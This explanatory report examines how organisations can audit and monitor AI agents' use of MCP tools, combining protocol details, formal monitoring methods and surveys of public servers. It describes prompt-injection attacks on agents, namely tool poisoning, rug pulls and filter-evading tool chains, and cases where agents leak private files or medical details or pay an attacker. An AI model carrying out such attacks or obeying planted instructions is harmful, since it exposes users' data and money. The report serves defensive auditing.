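# Monitoring and auditing AI agents' tool use when the tools are numerous and keep changing

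## How agents get their tools and what an audit would have to cover

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, using tools to act on other systems. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or paying an invoice. Anyone responsible for an agent's actions will want to know which tools it can use, whether those tools are safe, and what the agent did with them.

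Auditors of older business software could often start from a fixed list of connections, because programmers had built each one by hand. Agents increasingly receive their tools while they are running, from programs that other organisations operate and can change at any time. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports that the automation company Zapier alone offered a catalogue of 30,000 tools in 2025. Each tool call travels along a routing path, which can include other agents and services, to an endpoint, the network address or local process that receives it. Can an auditor review every endpoint and every routing path, and if not, what can ongoing monitoring reasonably require?

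Most of the evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard by which agents discover and call tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and donated it to a Linux Foundation fund in December 2025. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to agents. A local server runs on the user's machine, and a remote server runs elsewhere on the network. Agents also have tools that don't use MCP, such as a web browser, a command line or functions that a company writes into its own application.

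### One request, step by step

Under the Model Context Protocol standard, an assistant runs inside an application that keeps a separate connection to each server it uses (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The code editor Visual Studio Code, for instance, might have one connection to a remote server run by the error-tracking company Sentry and another to a local server that reads files.

The application requests the server's tool list over each connection. The server replies with a definition of each tool, which gives its name, a description in ordinary language, and the format for its inputs. The weather tool's definition specifies a required location and an optional choice of units. A definition only describes the code that runs, and the protocol does not require any check that the two match.

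The application then merges the definitions from all its servers and puts them into the model's context, the text that the model works from. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, stresses that the model picks a tool based on free text that the protocol does not validate and most monitoring systems never display. Servers can add annotations that describe how a tool behaves. But the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so an auditor cannot take an annotation as proof of what a tool does.

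The application intercepts the model's call, finds the server that offers the tool, and sends that server the tool's name and arguments. The specification recommends that the application show the inputs to a person before sending them, and that someone always be able to refuse the call, but applications can be set up to skip both steps. An example in Anthropic's developer documentation uses a single wildcard to approve all of a remote server's tools in advance, which would presumably include any tools the server added later.

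The server runs its code and returns a result, which may be text, an image, structured data or a link to another resource. It may instead return a question, such as a request for the user's GitHub name, and the application then repeats the call with the answer attached. Either way, the result goes into the model's context and shapes the next step. In one of the specification's examples, a shopping server's first tool returns a basket number, which the model has to pass to the second tool to add an item. A sequence in which one tool uses another's output is called a tool chain. Reviewing each tool separately does not establish what a chain can do. According to a March 2026 post on annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026), users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk belongs to the session and not to any one server.

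The model acts on text that strangers can write and rewrite, which exposes it to attack. In tool poisoning, a frequent example in the literature, an attacker hides instructions for the model inside a tool definition. The attack works because the model reads the full definition, while many applications show the user only a simplified version. The term comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025).

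A rug pull is a change that turns a tool harmful after a user or an auditor has approved it. Invariant Labs was describing a server that rewrites its tool definitions. Shen and colleagues use the term for changes in behaviour after an initial audit, which would include new code behind an unchanged definition.

Poisoned tool definitions are hard to detect from logs. The model reads all the definitions together, so a poisoned one can change what the agent does even if the agent never calls its tool. Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a definition from one server that changed how an agent used a trusted tool from another. A log of the calls would show only the trusted tool, and the altered arguments would be the only clue.

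### How the reachable set grows during use

A server can add, remove or change tools at any time, so the list an application fetched earlier may be out of date. Servers can offer to notify applications when the list changes, but an application has to subscribe to those notices. The architecture guide describes their delivery as "best effort" and advises applications to keep checking the list themselves. Of the 1,470 servers Microsoft examined, 226 declared that they could send such notices. The notices also cover only changes to the tool list, so an operator can replace the code behind a tool without triggering one, as long as the tool's definition stays the same.

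Tool search also widens the set of tools an agent can use. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, definitions in a typical setup with five servers can fill the model's context with about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) before any work begins, and Claude, Anthropic's model, gets worse at choosing tools once more than 30 to 50 are loaded. Developers can therefore hold back up to 10,000 definitions per request. The model searches them by keyword or pattern, and each search loads up to five matching tools by default.

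In Anthropic's version, the application still sends every tool definition with every request, including those it holds back from the model, so the operator has the full catalogue available for an audit. The response also includes the search and the tools it found. But it becomes hard to predict which few tools the model will have available at a given moment, and therefore which ones it will choose between.

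New servers come mostly through registries, which are public or private catalogues that list servers under stable names, and a person usually adds them to an agent's configuration. According to a 2026 Internet-Draft, a proposal filed with the internet standards body IETF, agents have no standard way to find out by themselves which web domains offer an MCP server. The draft proposes one that uses a fixed web address and a domain-name record that software could look up. If something like it is widely adopted, an agent could connect to new servers without anyone editing a configuration file.

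An agent may also hand part of a task to another agent. The main open standard for this is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. Each agent lists its abilities on an "agent card" at a fixed web address. One of Google's stated guiding principles for the standard is "opaque execution", meaning that agents work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work. An August 2026 article from the Agentic AI Foundation, the fund that now houses both standards, confirms that A2A does not describe what the other agent calls inside its own process, so an auditor cannot use it to trace the routing path past the handoff.

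The same can happen one step after an ordinary tool call, because a server may itself call further services. The technical means of following such calls have improved. The standard now fixes the names of the tracking identifiers that accompany a request, according to the announcement of the release candidate for its July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This lets a single trace (the linked record of an agent's calls, inputs and results during one task) run from the application through the server to whatever the server calls downstream, but only if every party along the way passes the identifiers on and shares its records. An outside vendor may have little reason to do so.

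General-purpose tools such as the browser and the command line have short, stable definitions but an unlimited range of destinations, so an auditor learns very little from reviewing the definitions. Microsoft gives the example of Magentic-One, its research system of cooperating agents, connected to an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub. The system can then do any GitHub task through that server, the command line or the website in a browser. An auditor who examined only the MCP server would have covered one of the three routes. Functions that a company writes into its own application are easier to audit because the company controls both the definition and the code, though the cycle of definition, choice, call and result is much the same.

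### What an auditor can ask a server since July 2026

MCP's maintainers published a major revision of the standard on July 28, 2026. Previously, an application opened a session with a handshake, and a server could give different tool lists to different connections. An auditor who connected separately could see a different list from the agent's even if everyone followed the rules. The revision removes the handshake and the session. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), each request now states the protocol version and the application's capabilities, and tool lists no longer vary by connection. They may still vary with the caller's authorization. An auditor with the same credentials as the agent should therefore get the same list at the same moment, if the server follows the rule.

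Every server that follows the revision must also answer a discovery request. The reply gives the protocol versions the server supports, its general capabilities and usually its name and version. It doesn't include tool definitions, so an auditor has to request those separately. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) describes the name as self-reported and unverified, and says applications should not base security decisions on it.

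Tool lists now come with a time for which an application may treat them as fresh, but servers may change their tools before that time runs out (Model Context Protocol, *Caching*, 2026). A list that arrives in several pages may also contain gaps or duplicates if the tools change between pages. The official Python development kit sets the freshness time to zero by default (Model Context Protocol, *Caching hints*).

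Requests to remote servers must now carry the tool's name in a header, a more useful change for monitoring. Gateways, the checkpoints between agents and servers, can use that name to authorise calls without opening the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Four activities that share the name "audit"

The simplest part of an audit is compiling an inventory, which lists the servers and tools available to an organisation's agents. An inventory can be complete and still not cover whether any of the tools is safe.

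In a review before use, a reviewer assesses whether agents should have each tool at all. The reviewer may read the tool's definition, inspect its code if available, and call it with test inputs. The findings describe the tool as it was on the day of the review.

Re-checking looks for drift, which is any change in a server or its tools after that review. The usual method is to store a content hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text or file changes, and compare it later. An application pins a tool when it accepts the tool only while its fingerprint matches the approved one. A fingerprint of the tool's definition would catch the rug pull that Invariant Labs described, but it would miss a change to a remote server's code that leaves the definition the same.

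Examining conduct means reading the record of what the agent did. This can reveal harm from combining tools that are each harmless on their own, which reviewing the tools one at a time would miss. But the review happens after the fact unless someone checks calls as they are made, and it doesn't cover actions the agent could have taken but didn't.

When an organisation says it "audits its agents' tools", it is often unclear whether it has listed the tools or reviewed them. A company that sends all its MCP traffic through one gateway could list every server its agents use through that gateway but have reviewed only a few of them.

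### Who the auditor is, and what each can see

The organisation that deploys the agent has the widest view. It knows the configuration, holds the credentials, receives the definitions and can record the calls. How much of this it uses depends on where it puts its controls. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) compares two arrangements. In the first, each server enforces its own rules, and the organisation will notice a compromised server only if that server keeps good logs. In the second, a gateway can pin the definitions of all servers and raise an alarm when one changes. A gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it, so a gateway on the network would miss the messages that a local server exchanges directly with the application on the same machine. The organisation also does not normally see inside a vendor's remote server.

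A registry holds the information that many publishers submit about their servers, so its operators can compare servers and find, for example, two that use the same tool names. It does not ordinarily record which agents use a server, with what permissions, or what they do with it.

Outside assessors include academic researchers, security firms and auditors hired by the deploying organisation. Microsoft's researchers, working as outsiders, took servers from two public registries, started each one, and had a language model write and run a test plan that called every tool at least once. The main obstacle was authorization. Many of the most popular servers connect to services that require an account, so the researchers could often collect the tool definitions but not test the tools. A hired assessor can ask the client for credentials, and will then see the same list of tools as the client's agents.

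A regulator is furthest removed from individual tool calls and works largely from documents, incident reports and whatever logs the deploying organisation kept. Official bodies can also publish guidance on what to look for, as the US National Security Agency did in May 2026 with *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The agency judged that authentication, authorization and input checks remain necessary, but that agentic systems, especially those built on MCP, bring risks that established cyber defences do not adequately address.

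## What reasoning alone shows about the limits of a full review

Some limits on a full review follow from how agents use tools and can be identified without surveying registries. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 90,200 tools on 10,121 public MCP servers, or about 8.9 per server. A firm whose agents can reach 200 servers of that average size has about 1,780 tools. At an hour per tool, one reviewer could check them all in a little under a working year, which is tedious but possible.

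The finished review could still miss a lot, for reasons that apply beyond MCP, including to functions a company writes for itself. Having the code makes some of these problems easier to handle.

### Harmless tools, harmful chains

Zha and colleagues describe a server with two tools. One runs commands but refuses any that contain a forbidden word, such as the command for deleting files. The other writes text to a file. An attacker can get the agent to write a script that contains the forbidden command and then run it. The filter checks only the script's name, so it lets the script run. Ordinary code analysis also misses the problem because neither function calls the other, and they are linked only when a model or a user picks the two tools in sequence. The researchers reproduced this chain and others in a sandbox.

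Order matters in a chain, so n tools make n(n-1) ordered pairs. The example firm has 1,780 tools, which make about 3.17 million pairs. Adding one more tool would create two new pairs for each existing tool, or 3,560 in total.

Screening this many pairs can still be cheap. Zha and colleagues had a language model judge whether one tool's output or side effects could feed into another, at about $0.00041 and 0.44 seconds per pair. At those rates, the firm could screen all its pairs for about $1,300 in 16 days, and a new tool would add 26 minutes. But the model worked from short summaries that an earlier step had drawn from source code, and the firm would not have the code of most remote servers.

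Following up on the results takes far more work. In a sample of 100 servers, the model rejected 79% of the possible links. If it rejected the same share of the firm's pairs, about 670,000 would remain, and a person spending ten minutes on each would need about 56 years.

Most pairs plausibly share no data or permissions, which is the usual argument for letting an auditor prune them, but the evidence for this is thin for tools on different servers. Zha and colleagues compared only tools on the same server. If the firm's tools were spread evenly across its servers, about 14,000 of its pairs, less than half a percent, would be on the same server. Tools on different servers probably share fewer files and databases, but they do share the model's context, and the model can copy anything that one tool returns into a call to another.

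Pruning is safer when the firm enforces the separation itself. If it divides its tools among 20 agents that cannot exchange data, with 89 tools each, the number of pairs falls by 95%, to about 157,000, and the firm doesn't have to guess which tools might interact. But no agent can then do a job that needs tools from two groups.

Longer chains are harder to review. In another of Zha and colleagues' cases, an agent opens an attacker's web page, clicks its file-selection button and uploads a private file, using three browser tools that each look ordinary. The firm's tools form 5.6 billion ordered triples. Scoring them all at the per-chain rates the researchers measured would cost about $8.4 million and take 220 years on the same setup. Their own search stopped at chains of four tools. An agent can also call the same tool repeatedly, so the number of possible chains is infinite unless their length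 is capped.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a way to reason about chains without listing them. The method starts with a set of capabilities and a set of rules for which capabilities together produce another. A program applies every rule whose conditions are met, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. The original set is safe if the expanded set contains no forbidden capability.

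Spera uses this model to prove that combining safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one. In the smallest example, two capabilities are each safe alone, but an agent with both can gain a forbidden third. A diagram that only links one capability to another cannot represent this joint requirement. Steps that depend on several others at once are common in ordinary work. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, though this figure does not measure how often they cause harm.

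Spera's calculation is fast, with a running time proportional to the size of the rule list, and checking a new tool takes one more pass. Removing a capability can never make a safe set unsafe, which is a good argument for giving agents fewer tools. But if the auditor has overlooked a rule, the program can certify a dangerous set as safe, and nobody has a complete list of the ways in which 1,780 tools written by strangers can interact.

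Spera also states that it is computationally hard (coNP-complete) to decide whether a given set is minimally dangerous, meaning dangerous but safe if any one member is removed. This appears to be wrong, because the same fast calculation settles the question when run on the whole set and then again with each member left out. Listing all the minimal dangerous sets is hard, though. If some harm needs 20 ingredients and either of two tools can supply each one, there are over a million such sets.

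### One tool, any address

If even one of the firm's 1,780 tools is a browser or a command line, the auditor can learn almost nothing about where data can go from even a perfect tool list. With a command line, the agent can also write and run new programs, so the auditor can't list everything the tools can do either.

A firm can keep the list of permitted destinations finite by writing it itself and blocking everything else. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) work out what this takes for an agent that tests websites for weaknesses and has permission to test every subdomain of example.com. A subdomain may be an alias for another company's servers or lead to a private address inside the client's network. A page within the permitted domain may also redirect the agent to a different domain.

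They solve this by translating the domain pattern into specific network addresses and ports, refusing private addresses unless someone has approved them, and renewing the translation at a set interval. Each redirect counts as a new request. In their example, the agent may request an administration page on example.com, but the system blocks the page's redirect to example-corp.com.

An approved destination can still pass data on. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, cite a case in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files on GitHub and publish them in a public area of the same site. A rule that approved GitHub as a destination would have allowed both steps. Restricting destinations gives the auditor a complete list of the endpoints an agent contacts directly, but data can still go from those endpoints to places not on the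 list.

### What a definition leaves undecided

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often a tool's description fails to match its code. They count a tool as inconsistent if it doesn't do what its description claims, or if it has effects that the description leaves out. For example, the description "search local files by name" leaves out an effect if the code also uploads the search term to a remote server, or first opens the folder to every user of the machine.

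Their program compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 public Python servers. It found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Most mismatches concerned the tool's main function, often because the description claimed more than the code could do, and about a quarter were undeclared side effects. The true rate is probably higher. When the researchers checked 200 tools that the program had passed, they found five mismatches, which would imply about 380 more among all the tools it passed. Many mismatches may be innocent, such as a description that nobody updated. The rates may not hold for private tools.

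An auditor can learn a great deal from source code, which Shi and colleagues could read, but David and colleagues show that no method can certify every possible tool. Suppose an auditor had a program that could always determine correctly whether a tool would ever attempt a forbidden action. Someone could then build a tool that runs an arbitrary computation and takes the forbidden action only if that computation finishes. The auditor's program would have to determine whether the computation ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in all cases.

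The result assumes that the tools are written in a general-purpose programming language, that the rules forbid at least one action such a tool can attempt, and that the checker must always give a definite and correct answer. An auditor can drop the third assumption and use a cautious checker that rejects any tool it cannot clear, including some harmless ones. The theorem rules out a perfect checker for an open set of tools, whether the company or someone else wrote them. Individual tools can still be easy to verify, such as a short function that converts temperatures.

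For remote servers, the auditor's more immediate problem is that they don't have the code. Tests from outside cover only the inputs the auditor tried, on the day of the test, and the operator can have the server treat customers differently. More testing makes it less likely that the auditor has missed some behavior, but cannot rule it out.

### The gap between checking and using

In a long-known programming flaw called "time of check to time of use", something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents, which read or validate something in one step and rely on it in a later one. An agent might find a free calendar slot and book it after someone else has taken it.

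The researchers built test tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking and travel. They looked for tasks in which a later tool call assumes that nothing has changed since an earlier one. A review of the field, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that three defences combined cut the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8%.

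*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains why the gap is hard to close in a browser. After the agent captures a page, the model takes seconds or longer to decide what to do. The page can change in the meantime, and the agent's click lands on whatever is there by then. Browsers offer no way to check a page and act on it in one indivisible step. Checking again just before the click shortens the gap but doesn't remove it.

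An audit has the same flaw on a longer timescale, because months may pass between the review of a tool and its use. More frequent re-checks shorten the gap, as they do in the browser. To close it, the firm has to run exactly what it checked. It can do this for a local server by keeping a copy of the approved code and running only that copy, although any outside service that the code calls can still change. It can't do this for a remote server, because the operator holds the code.

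### Rules that hold for tools nobody has reviewed

All of this assumes that safety comes from knowing the tools. A firm can instead limit what any tool can do, whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

David and colleagues give the clearest formal version. Their system places a monitor between the agent and the outside world. The monitor allows an action only if its target is within the permitted scope, its type is allowed and not expressly forbidden, it stays within budgets such as a maximum number of requests, and any declared disclosure goes to an approved recipient. They prove that the record of completed actions always obeys these rules, because an empty record obeys them and the monitor adds only actions that keep the record compliant. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The proof requires no assumptions about the model, which an attacker may control, and no advance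 knowledge of the tools.

The proof assumes that every relevant action reaches the monitor before it happens, with a correct description. If a tool can bypass the monitor, the guarantee no longer holds. To tell a request that reads a page from one that submits a form, the monitor must see the request before it is encrypted. The monitor doesn't inspect content, so a secret hidden inside a permitted message gets through.

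The assumption fails for much of what a remote server does. The firm can monitor the call to the server, but the server then acts on the vendor's machines, where the firm has no monitor. The guarantee therefore covers only what the firm's agents send. For local servers and the firm's own functions, the firm can run the code in a sandbox that forces all outgoing communication through the monitor.

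A monitor also needs good rules, which Doshi and colleagues derive with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers use in aviation. In their example, an agent resolves calendar conflicts with one tool that lists events, one that changes them and one that sends email. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. There is no attacker, and every tool works as intended.

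The analysis starts with the people affected, here the user and the other attendees, and what each of them values. Each value corresponds to a possible loss, and the next step is to find behaviour that could cause that loss. For example, the user values privacy, which would be lost in a leak, and putting private details in an email could cause one. The resulting requirement, in ordinary language, is that emails must leave out private information unless the user agrees.

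Software cannot enforce a sentence like that, so the researchers turn it into a precise rule. Under this rule, event details must be kept from people who are not attending, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain information that must be kept from its recipient. A second rule requires the agent to email every attendee after each change. The system then blocks some sequences of actions, requires others, allows safe ones without asking the user, and refers doubtful ones to the user.

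To apply such rules, the system has to know what each tool can do and which data is sensitive. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring servers to label each tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its output. The system could then stop anything labelled private from reaching a tool labelled as writing to the outside world. They tested the idea in Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps in a formal model up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found a leak in the model without the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The model was small, with three tools, and the researchers had not yet built the software to intercept real calls.

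If a label is false, the guarantee fails without warning. Suppose a tool that posts data to a website is labeled "read-only". The rule against sending private data to tools that write to outside systems doesn't apply, so the data leaves and the log shows a permitted call. The Alloy check would not catch this because it assumes the labels are correct. Labels that are too strict block legitimate work or produce needless questions, which users soon learn to click through.

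Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but that an open market would need trusted vendors or some form of certification. MCP's existing optional annotations are a poor start. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), a larger census, found that only 12.9% of 98,291 tools had a meaningful annotation for whether the tool could destroy something. Shi and colleagues also found side effects that would make a label based on the tool's description false.

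The firm can avoid relying on strangers' labels by labelling data itself according to its source. For example, it can label everything from its customer database secret and everything from the web untrusted. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, present a programming language in which every value carries such a label and any result computed from a secret value is also secret. They show, in a proof again checked in Lean, that changing the secrets does not affect what an outsider can observe, except possibly whether the program finishes. This holds for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes at run time.

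This kind of tracking is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL, an earlier defence that marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it. An attacker can arrange for a variable to stay unchanged when a bank balance is high. The variable then reveals something about the balance, but CaMeL still treats it as public.

The paper's own theorem also holds only if developers label the sources correctly and place a check wherever data could do damage. It assumes that all data sources are part of the program, but real external tools are not. FIDES, another earlier system, has a theorem that holds for any tools, but only for one fixed agent design.

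Strict rules also prevent some useful work. In Garby and colleagues' tests, CaMeL completed roughly half as many tasks with its strict rules enabled. An agent that may never act on untrusted data cannot pay a bill that arrives as a file. Garby and colleagues therefore let a program explicitly reclassify untrusted data as trusted. Attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both through this reclassification. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file, so the agent paid the wrong person without breaking any rule.

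### Which claims of completeness survive

Some limits on the example firm's review would remain however many staff it hired. It could not review every chain of calls open to its agents, or every address that an unrestricted browser might visit. No checker it used could correctly judge all possible code. Its own tests could not guarantee that a remote server will behave tomorrow as it did today.

The firm could support other claims if it spent enough money. It could read all 1,780 definitions and screen all 3.17 million pairs, then repeat the work for each new tool. It would have to say that the review covers pairs but not longer chains, and that the screening can miss problems.

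The firm can make the strongest claims if it accepts limits on how its agents use tools. If it lets agents connect only to approved destinations, it can list every endpoint they contact directly. If it runs local servers from stored copies, it knows that they are running the code it reviewed. If it routes all traffic through a monitor, it can guarantee that no agent takes a forbidden action that the monitor can see, even with a tool that nobody has examined. Each guarantee covers only the routes that the firm has closed off, and a single command line outside the monitor undoes the last one.

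## How many tools there are and how many an outsider can examine

Nobody has a complete count of agent tools. Published totals for public MCP servers range from tens of thousands to almost 1.2 million, largely because researchers looked in different places and counted different things.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, took the most detailed census. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a commercial registry, and found 73,338 possible MCP servers. Stein removed duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred, then used a language model to discard entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. Keeping only servers whose public description clearly listed their tools left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The tool count is based on developers' descriptions because Stein did not run the servers.

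Stein sorted the tools by what they do. Action tools, which change something outside the model, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as browsers and command lines, make up only 14% of published tools but about 45% of downloads. When agents use these general-purpose tools, even a perfect tool list does not show where data can go, as described in the previous section.

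"Use" here means downloads, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the servers. A download shows that someone installed a server, and Stein counts it as one use of every tool on that server. Remote servers need no download, so most of their use is missing. Human reviewers also agreed with the model's general-purpose label only 72% of the time. Such errors would have to be large to account for all the growth in action tools, but they make the 45% a rough figure.

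Stein found signs of AI help in 62% of new servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. The method detects only labels that AI coding tools leave in a project's history, so the true share is probably higher. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 over the same period. If agents can write tools for other agents, programmers' time no longer limits the supply, but careful review still takes human time.

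Servers that companies publish for their own products, such as PayPal's and GitHub's, offer under 5% of the tools in the census but account for 45 million of its 78 million downloads. An auditor could therefore cover much of the measured use by starting with these few thousand tools.

A later census found many more tools. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) were looking for advertisements in tool results and needed as many servers as they could find. They searched package registries, 41 directories and configuration files on GitHub, and tried the usual MCP addresses on any website with "mcp" in its hostname. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 remote endpoints, and the servers they could access listed 1,179,788 tools.

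Pouryousef and colleagues took their tool lists from running servers, including many that have no GitHub project, and counted a tool again for each server that offered it. The difference between their total and Stein's 177,436 is therefore not a growth rate.

### How fast the official registry grows

The official MCP registry is smaller but easier to follow over time. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports 3,510 active servers on April 30, 2026 and 18,966 on July 28, a net gain of about 174 a day. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* gives a similar rate of 195 a day between July 14 and August 22, when the registry listed 24,135 servers.

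*Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the registry held 49,562 latest-version records by October 24. That would be an increase of 348 a day since late July, but the two counts are not strictly comparable because Bharti counted only active servers, whereas the October figure may include inactive entries.

The increase in remote servers is further evidence that growth sped up. In the August count, 13,228 servers declared a remote endpoint. In October, Wang and colleagues found 31,326 active entries with a remote endpoint that met their technical criteria. Remote servers alone therefore grew by about 287 a day, faster than the whole registry had grown during the summer.

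A public body that reviewed every new server in the registry would have about 1,550 new tools to examine each day, based on the summer rate of 174 servers a day and the average of 8.9 tools per server that Zha and colleagues found. At an hour per tool, it would need around 190 reviewers at work every day of the week, not counting those needed to review changes to servers already listed.

The average hides large differences. Most of the servers that Microsoft examined in 2025 had four tools or fewer, while the largest had 256.

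However, not every listing is a working server. In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces and judged only about half of them valid. The others included placeholders, copies and abandoned projects. No marketplace covered everything, and only 6.9% of projects appeared in four or more. An auditor who combines several catalogues will miss fewer servers than one who relies on a single catalogue, but will have to remove many duplicates.

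Entries also build up in the official registry. Of the 19,099 servers Bharti saw over the three months, only 133 were missing at the end. A registry that rarely loses entries will gradually fill with servers that no longer work, unless someone tests them.

### Three levels of visibility

Examining a server requires more access than counting it. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) distinguishes three levels of visibility for someone deciding whether to trust a remote server.

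At the first level, the auditor reads the server's catalogue entry, which gives a short description and the declared connection type. This requires no contact with the server but reveals little about the tools. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) checked all 72,606 version records in the official registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them.

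At the second level, the auditor connects to the server and learns which protocol version it uses, whether the connection is encrypted, and how many tools it has. At the third, the server's tool list is open, so the auditor can search the tool definitions for hidden instructions. A server that requires a login usually asks for credentials before the connection is complete, so an outsider can examine only its catalogue entry.

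Sohail tried 179 endpoints from Smithery and the official registry and reached 76. Of those, 63 required a login, seven had open tool lists, and six failed during the connection. Sohail describes this as a trade-off between security and observability. A login that keeps strangers from using a server's tools also keeps them from checking whether the tools are safe. An organisation may therefore have to open an account with a server's operator before it can examine the tools.

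The trade-off is real, but the sample is too small to show how common it is. All seven open servers passed the security scanner that Sohail used, but this is almost no evidence about servers in general. The login figure also depends heavily on Smithery, which hosted 53 of the 63 servers that required a login. Its platform adds a login to the servers it hosts. Ten of the 20 servers that Sohail reached through the official registry required a login.

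The measurements are also old. Sohail dates them to June 2025, but the exact date is doubtful because Kraishan found no record in the official registry from before September 2025. The registry was still tiny when Sohail counted 29 remote endpoints in it.

### A thousand endpoints, probed twice

In a larger and more recent measurement, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 entries at random from the eligible remote servers in the official registry and contacted each one on October 24 and November 24, 2026, without using credentials or calling tools. Their results include the entries that failed to answer, so the figures show what an outsider would find when working through the registry.

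In October, a login blocked access to 292 of the 1,000 endpoints, and another 40 were unreachable. In November, the numbers were 275 and 119. Most of the rest (626 in October and 549 in November) answered in a recognisable version of the protocol.

The raw count probably overstates the rise in unreachable endpoints. A connection fault at a single host accounts for 47 of the November failures, and without that host's entries the number rises from 40 to 72. Each visit was also brief, so a server that was down for an hour would look the same as one that had closed for good. Login requirements changed much less. Of the 292 endpoints blocked by a login in October, 266 were still blocked in November and only six had become readable, so trying again later would not have helped an outsider much.

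The researchers had to send each server two kinds of request, because the July 2026 revision of MCP replaced the old opening handshake. In October, 499 endpoints answered only the old handshake, 29 answered only the new discovery request, and 98 answered both. An auditor who had used only the new request would have recognised 127 servers instead of 626. At 37 endpoints, the server demanded credentials for the new request but accepted the old handshake without any, so an auditor could have counted it as open or closed depending on which request they sent.

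An endpoint that answers either request may still not provide a tool list. Wang and colleagues sent two tool-list requests to each server that supported the new version. Both requests succeeded at 95 of 127 servers in October and 108 of 149 in November. The 626 endpoints that answered in October are therefore an upper estimate of how many an outsider could inspect.

### Why the login figures differ

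Sohail found that 63 of the 76 reachable servers (83%) required a login. Wang and colleagues give a seemingly comparable figure of 29%, but they included unreachable servers in the denominator and Sohail did not.

The figures are closer, at 35% and 29%, when they include all the endpoints each study tried, but the similarity is misleading. More than half of Sohail's endpoints were unreachable, and only seven of the 179 had open tool lists, while 626 of 1,000 in the October panel answered without a login. Most of the gap probably comes from where the servers were hosted. We cannot tell from these figures whether logins became more or less common between the two studies.

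*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used search engines that index services exposed on the internet to find 28,715 candidates, of which 7,973 proved to be live MCP servers. About 41% of the live servers required no login.

| Study | Endpoints in the count | Required a login | Answered without one |
|---|---|---|---|
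| Sohail | 179 from Smithery and the official registry | 63 (35%) | 7 (4%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers from search engines | 4,740 (59%) | 3,233 (41%) |
| Wang and colleagues, October | 1,000 random entries from the official registry | 292 (29%) | 626 (63%) |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | 332,130 from many public sources | 159,724 (48%) | 101,363 (31%) |

The rows don't add up to 100% where a study included endpoints that were dead or gave unusable answers. Zhou and colleagues had already removed such endpoints. Pouryousef and colleagues sent only the old handshake, so they would also have missed servers that support only the new version. The panel of 1,000 had fewer than 30 such servers.

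An operator may leave a server open by mistake. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers without a login and found that most were tests or demonstrations. One was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone who connected search more than 5,000 records. Outside auditors therefore see many experiments and a few serious mistakes, and should not assume that the servers behind logins are similar.

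### From a tool list to a test

Reading a tool's definition is also much easier than testing what the tool does. An outsider who calls an unfamiliar tool might send a message, delete a record or run up a bill for someone else. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore called only tools that appeared to be read-only, based on their annotations or on words such as "get" in their names. That ruled out 61% of the tools on the open servers. Some of the remaining calls failed, and other tools went untested because the researchers stopped calling a server after three errors in a row. They obtained a usable result from 214,186 tools, or 18% of those listed.

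In these tests, the researchers sent invented queries to look for advertisements, so a usable result does not mean they had checked the tool for safety. They also had to rely partly on the tools' names and annotations to decide which were safe to call.

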